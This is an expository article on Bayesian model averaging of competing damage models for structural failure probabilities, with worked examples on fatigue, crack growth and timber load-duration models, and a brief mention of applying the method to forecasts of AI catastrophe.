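# Bayesian model averaging of failure probabilities in structural reliability and AI risk

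## Damage, failure probability and uncertainty about the model

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method that combines the predictions of several competing models, weighting each model by its posterior weight, the probability that it is the right one given the data. Engineers use it in structural reliability, the study of how likely bridges, buildings and machines are to fail. A structure's failure probability is the probability that it fails within a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers often have more than one credible equation for how damage builds up in a material, and these equations lead to different failure probabilities.

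Construction timber, for example, weakens over the years under load, but no laboratory can wait fifty years for a result. In *Multimodel Bayesian Analysis of Load Duration Effects in Lumber Reliability*, Yang, Lysy and Wong (2021) fitted three published models of this weakening to the same breaking tests on western hemlock, in which the longest loads lasted four years. They then computed the timber's reliability over fifty years, and one model gave a noticeably worse figure than the other two. Wong (2020), in *Calibrating wood products for load duration and rate*, had compared the three models on ten groups of hemlock specimens and found that none fitted every group best, so the tests did not clearly settle which model to use. Whoever decides how thick a beam should be still needs one reliability figure, or at least a range wide enough to cover the disagreement.

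### Load, resistance and the reliability index

A structure fails when the load on it, S, exceeds its resistance, R, which is the load it can bear. Both quantities vary. Engineers call R − S, or any more complex function that is negative at failure, a limit-state function. Vrouwenvelder (2014) defines the failure probability as the probability that this function is negative.

Suppose that a beam's resistance R and load S are independent and normally distributed. R has a mean of 40 units and a standard deviation of 4, and S has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 3. The margin R − S is then normal with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The beam fails if the margin falls below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of this is 0.00135. The beam's reliability index, β, is therefore 3. For any failure probability p, whether or not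 the margin is normal, the index is defined as β = −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A higher index means a lower probability of failure.

| Reliability index β | Failure probability p |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | about 23 in 1,000 |
| 2.5 | about 6.2 in 1,000 |
| 3.0 | about 1.35 in 1,000 |
| 3.7 | about 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 4.0 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 4.2 | about 1.3 in 100,000 |

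Lowering β from 3.0 to 2.5 makes failure more than four times as likely, so two models whose β curves lie close together on a chart can differ several-fold in failure probability.

Design codes express their reliability targets as values of β. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), sets an annual target of 4.2 for the most common design situation. The target is 3.1 where failure would do little harm and extra safety is expensive, and 4.7 where failure would be grave and safety is cheap. The committee derived these values from cost-benefit analysis, and they exclude failures due to human error or ignorance.

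The value of β depends on the period it covers. If outcomes in different years are independent, a yearly β of 4.2 corresponds to about 3.2 over fifty years. The years are not independent for fatigue, the damage caused by repeated loading, because a beam with a bad weld has the same bad weld every year. Maljaars, Leander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Models and methods for probabilistic safety assessment of steel structures* that the yearly and fifty-year targets in the European design standard are therefore inconsistent with each other for fatigue.

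### Adding up damage with Miner's rule

Fatigue failures seldom require an extreme load, because ordinary loads can cause them if repeated often enough. A damage-accumulation model is an equation for how damage grows under load from 0 (intact) to 1 (failed). According to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019), the Palmgren–Miner rule, or Miner's rule, is by far the most used of these models in fatigue design.

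The rule starts from laboratory tests in which engineers load specimens in cycles of constant size until they break. If specimens last N cycles at a given size, each such cycle uses up 1/N of the life. A structure that has gone through n₁ cycles at one load level, n₂ at another and so on has the damage

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

and fails when D reaches 1. Take an invented steel joint on a road bridge, with stress measured in megapascals (MPa):

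| Stress range | Cycles to failure, N | Cycles per year, n | Life used per year, n/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MPa | 16,000,000 | 160,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 MPa | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.02 |
| 200 MPa | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.01 |

The joint uses up 4% of its life each year and should fail after 25 years. The 2,500 heaviest cycles do as much damage as the 160,000 lightest because doubling the stress cuts the joint's life to an eighth, which is typical for welded steel.

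The figure of twenty-five years is much less certain than it looks. Nominally identical specimens break at widely scattered cycle counts because each has its own hidden flaws. Maljaars and colleagues collected 1,477 tests to failure on one type of welded attachment, and the spread they report implies that the middle 95 per cent of lives at a single stress range span a factor of about 15. N is therefore always the count by which some chosen proportion of specimens has broken. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (Cartiaux, Ehrlacher and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the rule preserves this proportion under mixed loads, so if the engineer reads N off the curve at which 5 per cent of specimens have broken, 5 per cent of such joints will have failed when D reaches 1. The main assumptions are that all the randomness lies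 in the initial state of the specimen and that each cycle then does a fixed amount of harm to a specimen in a given state.

The damage at which failure occurs also varies. A common convention is to give it a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For the bridge joint, if we treat the cycle counts as exact, the probability that the joint has already failed is about 1.5 in 1,000 after ten years, when D is 0.4, and about 5.5 in 100 after fifteen years, when D is 0.6. Over those five years, β falls from roughly 3 to 1.6.

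Miner's rule adds up the damage from each load, so its total is the same in any order, but in some materials the order of the loads affects the damage. *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) reports tests on woven laminates that had already suffered an impact. Low loads followed by high ones did more damage than high followed by low, and the specimens failed before Miner's sum had reached 1.

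Other equations have competed with Miner's for decades. In 1960, Leve proposed raising each fraction n/N to a power greater than 1 before adding them. Like Miner's sum, this one doesn't depend on the order of the loads, but the mixture of loads affects it differently. With a power of 2, the predicted life of the bridge joint is 41 years instead of 25. A test at one constant load has only one fraction, which reaches 1 at the same time whatever the power. The tests used to measure N therefore can't be used to choose between the two predictions.

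### Growing cracks and the Paris–Erdogan law

A second family of models follows the crack itself. The Paris–Erdogan law, often just Paris's law, relates the growth of a crack in one load cycle to the severity of the stress at its tip:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ, with ΔK = Y Δσ √(πa)

Here a is the size of the crack, N the number of cycles, Δσ the stress range and Y a correction for the geometry. C and m are constants that engineers estimate from tests. ΔK, the stress intensity range, rises with the size of the crack, so a crack grows faster the larger it gets. With Y = 1 and m other than 2, the equation has an exact solution, which Jia, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics*, use to predict remaining life. The number of cycles a crack needs to grow from size a₀ to a critical size a_f is

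N_f = (a_f^(1−m/2) − a₀^(1−m/2)) / [(1 − m/2) C (Δσ√π)ᵐ]

In the review by Maljaars and colleagues, typical values for a weld are m = 3, C = 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ (in newtons and millimetres) and an initial crack depth of 0.15 mm. If the stress range is 150 MPa, Y stays at 1 and the plate fails when the crack is 8 mm deep, the formula gives a life of about 1.3 million cycles. The crack is less than 1 mm deep for about 70% of those cycles.

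Many versions of the law add a threshold, a value of ΔK below which the crack does not grow. In this example ΔK starts at 3.3 MPa√m. Maljaars and colleagues list a mean threshold of 2.5, which they infer from a British standard, and another of 4.4, from the JCSS code. The plate fails after 1.3 million cycles with the lower value, but the crack does not grow with the higher one. The two values come from tests under different conditions, so the engineer has to judge which tests the real joint resembles, and that judgement determines whether the predicted life is finite or unlimited. Similarly, two of the three timber models have a threshold and one does not.

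Rival models sometimes agree more closely than this. Maljaars and colleagues report that studies comparing Miner-type calculations with crack-growth calculations generally reach similar reliability levels, and they regard this as grounds for using either. Sometimes, however, the two agreed only after calibration, for instance of the initial crack size. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent predictions, because the two approaches may still disagree about a joint for which nobody has calibrated them.

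### Three kinds of uncertainty

The 25-year figure for the bridge joint has several problems, which call for different remedies. JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling* distinguishes physical, statistical and model uncertainty.

Physical uncertainty is randomness in loads and materials, such as next year's lorry loads or the flaws in a particular weld. Further analysis cannot reduce it. According to JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles*, it changes only if the physical problem changes, for example if the builder uses another grade of steel.

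Statistical uncertainty, or parameter uncertainty, is uncertainty about the numbers in an equation. If the figure of 2 million cycles at 100 MPa is based on a dozen specimens, testing another dozen could change it. More tests of the same kind will reduce this uncertainty.

Model uncertainty is doubt about the equation itself, such as whether to add the fractions or their squares, or whether a threshold exists. A thousand more tests at constant load would give a precise estimate of N but would not help to choose between 25 and 41 years. An interval that reflects only parameter uncertainty is therefore too narrow, and with more data it can become very narrow around a wrong answer. Wong makes the same observation about timber, where predictions fifty years ahead are based on accelerated tests.

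Engineers usually keep one model and multiply some part of its output by a random correction factor. JCSS's *Fatigue Models For Metallic Structures* applies such a factor to the stress at a crack tip, with a mean of 1 and a typical spread of 15 to 25 per cent, which engineers can estimate by comparing calculation with experiment. This is sensible where the errors in the laboratory resemble the errors in service. The factor helps less when two equations agree in the laboratory but diverge in service, and it then seems better to keep both equations and decide how much weight to give each.

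### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Assigning a probability to an equation requires a broader notion of probability than frequency, because a 70 per cent probability that a model is right does not mean it is right in 70 per cent of cases. Structural engineers have largely accepted this broader notion. JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code* treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which are at best good estimates of the frequencies one would observe.

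Bayes' rule governs how such beliefs should change with evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new data, and the likelihood is the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability after the data. Suppose an inspector thinks a crack is equally likely to be slow-growing or fast-growing. The next measurement shows an amount of growth that had a 10 per cent chance if the crack was slow-growing and a 30 per cent chance if it was fast-growing. The products are 0.05 and 0.15, so the posterior is 25 per cent for slow and 75 per cent for fast. Hypotheses that made the observed data more likely gain probability relative to the others, and a hypothesis that spread its probability thinly over many outcomes gains little from any one of them.

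Jia and colleagues applied the rule to fatigue tests on eight aluminium joints from a public NASA dataset. They learned a prior for C and m from six of the joints, updated it with the early crack measurements from a seventh, and predicted that joint's remaining life. It lasted another 4,001 cycles, close to the mean of their prediction. When they instead used a prior from published values for the same material, the uncertainty bounds on the crack length were wider, yet some of the measurements still fell outside them. With few data, the prediction depends heavily on the prior, and a prior taken from published values can be a poor one.

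In that study, the hypotheses were values of C and m within one equation. BMA can apply the same rule to whole equations because the competing models all assign probabilities to the failures of the same specimens.

People who forecast AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control caused by AI systems, also start from different ideas about how it would happen and arrive at different probabilities. Governments and companies that have to act on those forecasts are in a similar position to the engineer with three timber models. Can they combine the forecasts in the same way, when the catastrophe has never happened and AI systems change from year to year?

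## How Bayesian model averaging weights rival models

If exactly one model on a list is right, the probability of failure is the failure probability under each model, multiplied by the probability that this model is the right one, and summed over the list. Yang and colleagues write the rule for timber as

P(failure | y) = Σₖ P(failure | Mₖ, y) × P(Mₖ | y)

where y is the test data and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models. The first factor is the failure probability an engineer would report after fitting model Mₖ alone. It already allows for parameter uncertainty, because it averages over the parameter values that remain plausible after the tests. The second factor is the model's posterior weight. If two models give 2 and 6 failures in 1,000 and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined failure probability is 3 in 1,000.

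For timber the first factor has no formula, so Yang and colleagues simulate it. For each model they draw 500 sets of parameter values from the posterior, expose each set to 100,000 random fifty-year load histories and count the failures, which gives 500 failure probabilities per model. To combine the models, they go through the 500 draws again, each time picking a model at random in proportion to its weight and keeping that model's failure probability. The mean of the 500 kept probabilities is the BMA estimate. The middle 95 per cent form an interval that reflects uncertainty about both the choice of model and its parameter values.

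### Marginal likelihoods and Bayes factors

The weights come from Bayes' rule, with whole models as the hypotheses. A model with unknown parameters gives the data a different probability for each parameter value, so one has to average these probabilities over the prior for the parameters. The result is the marginal likelihood:

P(y | Mₖ) = ∫ P(y | θ, Mₖ) P(θ | Mₖ) dθ

where θ stands for the parameters of model Mₖ. The posterior weight is then

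P(Mₖ | y) = P(y | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

Two models are easier to compare using odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, offer a rough scale for interpreting it. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is hardly worth mentioning, one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. The labels depend on what is at stake. For example, they cite a proposal that a defendant should be convicted on forensic evidence alone only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

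Suppose a factory tests ten steel anchors at a set load and none of them fails. An engineer has two models of the chance that an anchor fails such a test. In model A, the failure rate is fixed at 0.1. In model B, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Under model A, the probability of ten passes is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. Under model B, it is the average of (1 − r)¹⁰ over all failure rates r from 0 to 1, which is 1/11, or 0.091. The Bayes factor is 3.8 in favour of A. If the engineer gave the models equal prior probabilities, A now has a weight of 0.349/(0.349 + 0.091) = 0.79 and B has 0.21.

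For the eleventh anchor, model A still predicts a failure probability of 0.1. Model B, updated on ten passes, predicts 1/12, or 0.083. The BMA prediction is 0.79 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.083, which is about 0.097.

| Tests, all passed | Marginal likelihood, A | Marginal likelihood, B | Weight of A | BMA prediction for the next anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.091 | 0.79 | 0.097 |
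| 30 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.57 | 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.036 |

A leads after ten tests, even though B can fit the result perfectly with a failure rate of zero, because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior rather than taking its maximum. Half of B's prior lies on failure rates above 0.5, where ten passes have a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Before the tests, B assigned the same probability, 1/11, to every possible number of failures from none to ten, while A assigned 93 per cent of its probability to none, one or two. If three or more anchors had failed, B would have led. BMA therefore penalises a flexible model for spreading its probability over many outcomes, without any separate rule against flexibility.

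Kass and Raftery also describe the marginal likelihood as a running forecast score, the product of the probabilities that a model gave to each result based only on the results before it. Model A gave each pass a probability of 0.9. Model B gave the first pass 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth, and the product of these is again 1/11. B's forecasts were worse than A's for the first eight tests, equal for the ninth and better for the tenth. B's total score overtakes A's only after 34 passes in a row. On this reading, a Bayes factor compares two forecasting records, and the comparison makes sense even if neither model is true.

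### The BIC approximation

The integral is easy for the anchors, but for most damage models it is not. A common shortcut, which Yang and colleagues use for timber, is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BICₖ = −2 log L̂ₖ + dₖ log n

Here L̂ₖ is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, dₖ is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The quantity exp(−BICₖ/2) then replaces the marginal likelihood. This approximation comes from treating the likelihood as a bell-shaped peak around the best fit, calculating the volume under it, and dropping every term that does not grow with n. The prior for the parameters is among the dropped terms, so the engineer doesn't have to specify one.

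The BIC approximation works poorly for the anchors. Model B fits best at a failure rate of zero, where L̂ is 1, so exp(−BIC/2) is 1/√10, or 0.316, while the correct value is 0.091. The weights come out at 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.79 and 0.21. The approximation is inaccurate here because there are only ten observations and the best fit lies at the edge of the possible range, where the likelihood is not bell-shaped.

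According to Kass and Raftery, the BIC approximation to a Bayes factor generally stays wrong by some factor however large the sample is. They consider it adequate for telling weak evidence from strong, but very poor in some comparisons where the models differ by many parameters. The sample size n used in BIC can also be ambiguous. For pass-or-fail tests it is the number of tests, but for lifetimes some statisticians count only the specimens that failed. The choice matters in fatigue and timber experiments, where many specimens are still intact at the end.

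*Bayesian inference and model comparison for metallic fatigue data* (Babuška, Sawlan and colleagues, 2015) provides a check of BIC on real test data. It compares models of fatigue life on 85 aluminium specimens, 12 of which had not broken when the tests stopped. One model has a single fatigue limit, a stress below which specimens do not break, and another lets the limit vary from specimen to specimen. Both have six parameters, so BIC penalises them equally. Their BIC values imply a Bayes factor of about 540,000 in favour of the varying limit. The marginal likelihoods, estimated by simulation, imply about 650,000 with one set of priors and 1.8 million with another. All three Bayes factors leave the single-limit model with practically no weight, so using BIC makes little difference here. However, a quicker approximation to the same marginal likelihoods gave a Bayes factor of only about 2,000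 with the first set of priors, an error large enough to decide the weights if the models were more closely matched. Babuška and colleagues attribute the gap to the complicated shape of the likelihood.

### Priors on models and on parameters

An engineer has to choose a prior over the models and a prior over the parameters within each model. The prior over the models directly affects their weights. If the engineer had given model A a prior probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, its weight after ten passes would be 0.49 rather than 0.79.

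Equal priors are a common default, but they depend on which models are listed. If someone adds a near-copy of B and gives each of the three models a prior of one third, A's weight falls to 0.66 without any new evidence. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, warn that standard priors can concentrate probability on clusters of similar models in this way.

The prior on a model's parameters can affect its weight much more than its predictions. Suppose the engineer knows that no anchor of this kind fails more than one time in five, and restricts model B to failure rates between 0 and 0.2. B's marginal likelihood rises from 0.091 to 0.416, which is more than A's, and its weight rises from 0.21 to 0.54. But its predicted failure probability for the next anchor falls only from 0.083 to 0.066. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that weights are often quite sensitive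 to prior assumptions, while estimates within a single model usually are not.

The Bayes factor remains sensitive to the prior even with more data. Once the tests have ruled out rates above 0.2, the narrower prior is five times as dense as the wider one over every remaining rate, so using it multiplies the Bayes factor by about five, whether there are a hundred tests or a million. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, which limits how wide its prior can be. For a parameter with no natural upper limit, an analyst who wants to appear neutral may choose an enormously wide prior, which spreads the model's probability so thinly that the Bayes factor favors the simpler rival almost regardless of the data. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. Kass and Raftery recommend recomputing the Bayes factor under a range of priors, for example with the spread halved and doubled.

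Zhang and Shields (2017), in *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities*, tested both sorts of prior on the strength of ship steel. They generated artificial strength data from a lognormal distribution to see which of seven candidate distributions would receive the most weight. They set the parameter priors using old test records for four grades of steel, one of which was the right grade, and also tried a prior with no such information. With ten data points, the weights were spread over all seven candidates, and the Weibull distribution's weight ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 depending on the parameter prior.

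Zhang and Shields then gave a wrong distribution a prior probability of 0.9. With four of the five parameter priors, enough data overcame this. The fifth was based on 33 tests of a similar grade of steel, whose strength varied about half as much as that of the correct grade. It led to the wrong distribution even after 10,000 data points, and even when the correct distribution, the lognormal, had started with a probability of 0.9. That prior had left almost no probability on the true parameter values, so the lognormal model scored badly although its form was correct. This is probably the more worrying result for an engineer, because old records for a similar steel look like a sensible source of priors.

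### Uncertainty within and between models

BMA also gives the uncertainty around its average. For any quantity with mean mₖ and variance Vₖ under model Mₖ, and with wₖ as the model's posterior weight,

total variance = Σₖ wₖVₖ + Σₖ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the BMA mean. The first sum is the uncertainty that remains within each model, and the second measures how far the models disagree. For given models, priors and data, the total is fixed, and *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (2024) suggests comparing the terms to see which contributes most to the width of a prediction interval.

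For the anchors, model A adds nothing to the first sum because it fixes the failure rate, and model B adds 0.00122. The second sum is only 0.00005, about 4 per cent of the total, because the two predictions, 0.1 and 0.083, are close together. More tests would therefore help this engineer more than a better choice between A and B.

The second sum covers only the disagreement among models on the list. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes how a group of economists and energy experts forecast oil prices in the early 1980s with ten models. Under the group's reference scenario, the forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90 per cent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The group had also run the models under eleven other scenarios, one of which resembled what happened, but a range based on the reference scenario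 alone gives all eleven zero weight.

The usual alternative is to pick the best model and ignore the rest, which understates the uncertainty even more than Bayesian model averaging (BMA) does. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, report that averaging predicted new data better than single models did in their examples. The gain can be small. In an example that involved identifying liver patients at high risk of death, 81 per cent of the patients BMA placed in the high-risk group died, against 75 and 72 per cent for two methods that select a single model. In a published comment on the paper, Draper calls this result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA", noting that each figure has a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

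### Averaging small probabilities

Failure probabilities in structural engineering are often tiny, and averages of tiny numbers behave in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.9 and gives a failure probability of one in a million, while another has a weight of 0.1 and gives one in a thousand. The average is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009

or about one in ten thousand. The second model supplies 99 per cent of it. If the favoured model's figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average would change by less than 10 per cent, but halving the weight of the other model would roughly halve the average. For the two models to contribute equally, the pessimistic one would have to fall to a weight of about one in a thousand, which would take further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 110 against it.

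This makes the problems with priors and with BIC more serious. A fivefold error in a Bayes factor does not matter much if the models predict 0.1 and 0.083. Here, understating the evidence for the pessimistic model fivefold would leave the average at less than a third of its proper value. An analyst's time is therefore better spent on the unlikely, pessimistic model than on refining the likely one. Reporting the two probabilities and their weights next to the average also helps, since neither model predicts anything near one in ten thousand.

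An analyst who wants a combined reliability index, β, should average the models' failure probabilities, as Yang and colleagues do, and then convert the result to β. Averaging the indices directly is another mistake, and an easy one to make because design codes state their targets as values of β. Suppose two equally likely models give β of 3 and 4. Their failure probabilities are 13.5 and 0.3 in 10,000, which average 6.9 in 10,000, a β of 3.2. An engineer with 10,000 such beams in service should therefore expect 6.9 failures. Averaging the indices gives a β of 3.5, or 2.3 failures in 10,000, and does not follow from the rule of probability at the start of this section. When the indices are positive and differ, averaging them always gives too low a failure probability, because each further step up in β reduces the probability by less than the one before.

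### Conditions for the weights

The formulas produce weights for almost any set of models, but those weights are a sound basis for prediction only if five conditions hold.

1. The models address the same event. If one model gives the yearly probability that a beam cracks and another gives the fifty-year probability that it collapses, their weighted average is not the probability of anything.

2. Each model gives a probability to the same data. A model that does not say how likely the test results were has no marginal likelihood and cannot receive a posterior weight. If two models have been fitted to different specimens, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods is meaningless. The scale has to match as well: where one model describes the number of cycles to failure and another describes its logarithm, the analyst must convert one before comparing them.

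3. There are data, and they separate the models where the prediction is made. Without data, the posterior weights are simply the prior weights. The same is true if the models give the data equal probability, however many data there are. For example, tests at constant load give a Bayes factor of 1 between Miner's rule and Leve's variant, which differ only under mixed loads. It is also possible for tests to separate the models in the wrong place. A model may get a high weight because it predicts failures well under the heavy loads of the laboratory, when the question is about lighter loads over fifty years.

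4. One of the candidates is adequate. Clyde and George explain the weights through a story in which one of the listed models is first drawn at random, then its parameters, then the data. The weights are probabilities within that story, and they add up to 1 even if every model is poor. Suppose 300 of 1,000 anchors fail, and the only candidates are a fixed rate of 0.1 and a fixed rate of 0.6. The Bayes factor in favour of 0.1 is more than ten trillion, so BMA predicts a failure rate of 0.1 with near certainty, a third of the rate in the tests. One cannot escape by putting every conceivable model on the list. Draper calculates that for only ten pass-or-fail results, the set of all possible models already has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many for ten results to choose among. Statisticians call the situation M-open when the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down, and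 some of them then prefer other weights, such as stacking, which go by predictive performance on held-out data.

5. The process stays the same. Clyde and George define the BMA prediction for a future observation "from the same process" as the data. If the factory switches to a different alloy, the weights of 0.79 and 0.21 still describe how well the two models forecast the old anchors. Whether they apply to the new ones is a judgement about alloys, which the engineer has to make separately, and the formula will give the same 0.097 either way until someone tests the new anchors.

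## Averaging damage models for timber and for growing cracks

A board that bears a load for a minute may break if the same load stays on it for a year. Engineers call this the duration-of-load effect, and building standards must allow for it because a roof beam carries snow for weeks and its own weight for decades. The western hemlock tests that Yang and colleagues used show the effect in two ways.

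In the first set of tests, researchers at the Forintek laboratory in British Columbia bent 697 boards under a steadily rising load until they broke. Boards that took about a minute to break had a mean strength of 47.8 MPa, while those that took about ten hours averaged 44.8 MPa, 6 per cent less. In the second set, 997 boards carried a constant load for between three months and four years. The load was either 20.7 MPa, which would break roughly the weakest 5 per cent of boards in a one-minute test, or 31.0 MPa, which would break the weakest 20 per cent. Wong reports that of the 198 boards meant to carry the lower load for four years, 4 broke within seconds, while the load was still rising, and another 42 broke during the four years. The laboratory then broke all the surviving boards under a rising load, so all 1,694 boards have a recorded failure.

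Since 1951 engineers have fitted curves to results like these, showing how the time to failure depends on the size of a constant load. But the load on a real beam changes with the weather and the occupants. To predict how long the beam will last, engineers need an equation that gives the damage under any history of loads.

### Three equations for damage in timber

In all three models, α(t) is the damage to a board at time t and τ(t) is the load. The first two also use the board's short-term strength τₛ, the load at which it would break in a one-minute test.

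The US model, which Gerhards proposed in 1979, is the simplest:

dα/dt = exp(−A + B τ(t)/τₛ)

In the model, boards differ only in their short-term strength, and the rate of damage rises exponentially as the load approaches that strength. Under a constant load τ, a board with short-term strength τₛ lasts about exp(A − Bτ/τₛ) hours. Wong's fit to the hemlock data gives A = 68.46 and B = 79.65, so a board loaded to 80 per cent of its short-term strength lasts about five days. At 70 per cent it lasts 38 years, and at 60 per cent more than 100,000 years. The model's three parameters are A, B and the spread of short-term strength among boards.

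Foschi and Barrett published the Canadian model in 1982. With time in hours, it is

dα/dt = [aτₛ(τ(t)/τₛ − σ₀)₊]ᵇ + [cτₛ(τ(t)/τₛ − σ₀)₊]ⁿ α(t)

The subscript plus means that a negative bracket counts as zero, so a load below the fraction σ₀ of the board's short-term strength does no damage. The first term starts damage in an intact board. The second is proportional to the damage already present, so a damaged board deteriorates faster than a sound one under the same load. Each board has its own values of a, b, c, n and σ₀, and the model uses ten parameters to describe how these values vary among boards. In Wong's best fit, σ₀ is about 0.6 for a typical board, but the 95 per cent interval for the relevant parameter corresponds to values from about 0.28 to 0.71.

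The third model, by Wong and Zidek (2019), treats damage as a random process. Two identical boards under identical loads can accumulate different amounts of damage, because each increment is a random draw from a gamma distribution. Under a constant load, the expected damage at time t is ξη(t), where

η(t) = u g(t) (τ − τ*)₊

Here ξ and u are scaling constants, τ* is a threshold in MPa, and g(t) describes how damage rises with time under load. For a varying load, the model divides the load into thin layers and measures how long the load has exceeded each one. In Wong's fit, g is flat for the first five seconds, then rises as time to the power 0.027 until about 97 days, and after that as time to the power 0.094. After day 97, each doubling of the time under load therefore adds about 7 per cent to the expected damage. The estimated threshold is 4.35 MPa, but it could be zero. The model has eight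 parameters.

These fits differ sharply at moderate loads. For a typical board under 22 MPa, half the median short-term strength, the best fits of the US and Canadian models predict practically no damage in fifty years, while the gamma-process model predicts damage that keeps growing throughout that period.

### The weights for the three timber models

To apply BMA, Yang and colleagues needed plausible parameter values for each model. The gamma-process model has an explicit likelihood, so they could use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For the US model, they approximated the posterior with a normal distribution.

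The Canadian model has no explicit likelihood, so it was fitted by simulation. The computer picks a set of parameter values, simulates the whole experiment with them, and tends to keep the set only if the simulated results resemble the real ones. The comparison uses 19 evenly spaced percentiles of the failure times in each test and the share of boards that survived the constant load.

Yang and colleagues then took each model's BIC from Wong's earlier paper and gave the three models equal prior probabilities. Only differences in BIC affect the weights, so the table shows how far each BIC is above the lowest.

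| Model | Parameters | Highest log-likelihood | BIC | Difference from lowest | exp(−difference/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3 | 2960 | −5898 | 290 | about 10⁻⁶³ | 0.00 |
| Canadian | 10 | 3131 | −6188 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Gamma process | 8 | 3122 | −6184 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.12 |

The evidence against the US model, relative to the other two, is overwhelming. The split between the Canadian and gamma-process models is much less secure, because their BICs differ by only 4 and small changes in the calculation can alter the weights a lot. Wong's paper gives the gamma-process model's BIC as −6184 in one place and −6185 in another. Using the second figure lowers the Canadian model's weight from 0.88 to 0.82 and raises the gamma-process model's from 0.12 to 0.18. Wong also reports a likelihood ratio of 55 between the two models, which is e⁴, but the BIC formula halves the gap before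 exponentiating, so the ratio should be e², or 7.4. A ratio of 55 would give the gamma-process model a weight of only 0.02.

Wong estimated the likelihood of the Canadian model from 100,000 simulated failure times per group and took the highest value among 500 sets of parameters. That value may be below the true maximum because only 500 sets were tried, or above it because of simulation noise. If the estimate of 3131 were too high by 2, the models would have equal weights.

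The weight of the gamma-process model also depends on how far Wong refined it. The function g can change its power at one or more breakpoints, and Wong added breakpoints until the BIC stopped improving. The BIC was −6172 with one breakpoint and −6185 with two. Stopping at one would have given the model a weight of about 0.0003 against the Canadian model, which would have practically eliminated the most pessimistic of the three models. The BMA formula would not have shown that a slightly better version existed.

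### Fifty years of simulated loads

To get from damage equations to reliability, Yang and colleagues simulated what a beam might carry over fifty years. Each simulated beam bears the permanent weight of the building plus one of three varying loads:

- In a house, the ordinary load from the occupants changes every ten years on average. About once a year an extraordinary load is added, for two weeks on average.
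- Snow can fall between November and April, which the simulation divides into ten half-month periods. Each period has a certain chance of snow, based on records for the city in question, and a random load if it comes.
- Wind matters only in the strongest storm of each year, which lasts three hours.

A performance factor, φ, scales the total load, so a higher φ means the designer allows more stress in the timber. With φ = 1, the ordinary stress in a house beam is about 4.7 MPa, less than a quarter of the lower constant load in the laboratory.

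The simulations give sensible results. Beams are less reliable under snow in Quebec City than in Vancouver, where winters are milder. They are also less reliable under Quebec City's snow than under Halifax's wind, although the peak loads are similar, because snow loads last for weeks rather than hours.

The Canadian model gives the highest β of the three models for house loads, snow in both cities and wind, and the gamma-process model gives clearly the lowest. The Canadian model, which has 88 per cent of the weight, is thus the most optimistic. However, Wong found that it followed the failures under constant load more closely than the other two, and those failures matter most for a building. Only 224 of the 1,694 boards broke during the period of constant load, but the likelihood depends on every board, including the strongest, which the gamma-process model described best and which would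 hardly ever fail in service.

Suppose that the Canadian model gives a β of 3.0 and the gamma-process model 2.5. Their failure probabilities are then 1.35 and 6.2 in 1,000. With weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the average is 1.9 in 1,000, and the gamma-process model supplies almost two-fifths of it. With equal weights, the average would be 3.8 in 1,000. An error of 2 in one simulated log-likelihood could shift the weights this far and so double the averaged failure probability.

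Yang and colleagues' formulas average failure probabilities, but for their plotted curves they convert the 500 sampled probabilities to β before averaging. In the illustration, averaging β would give 2.94, which corresponds to a failure probability of 1.6 in 1,000, about 15 per cent too low. Averaging β also understates the failure probability within a single model, especially the Canadian one, whose values of β vary widely because its parameters are very uncertain.

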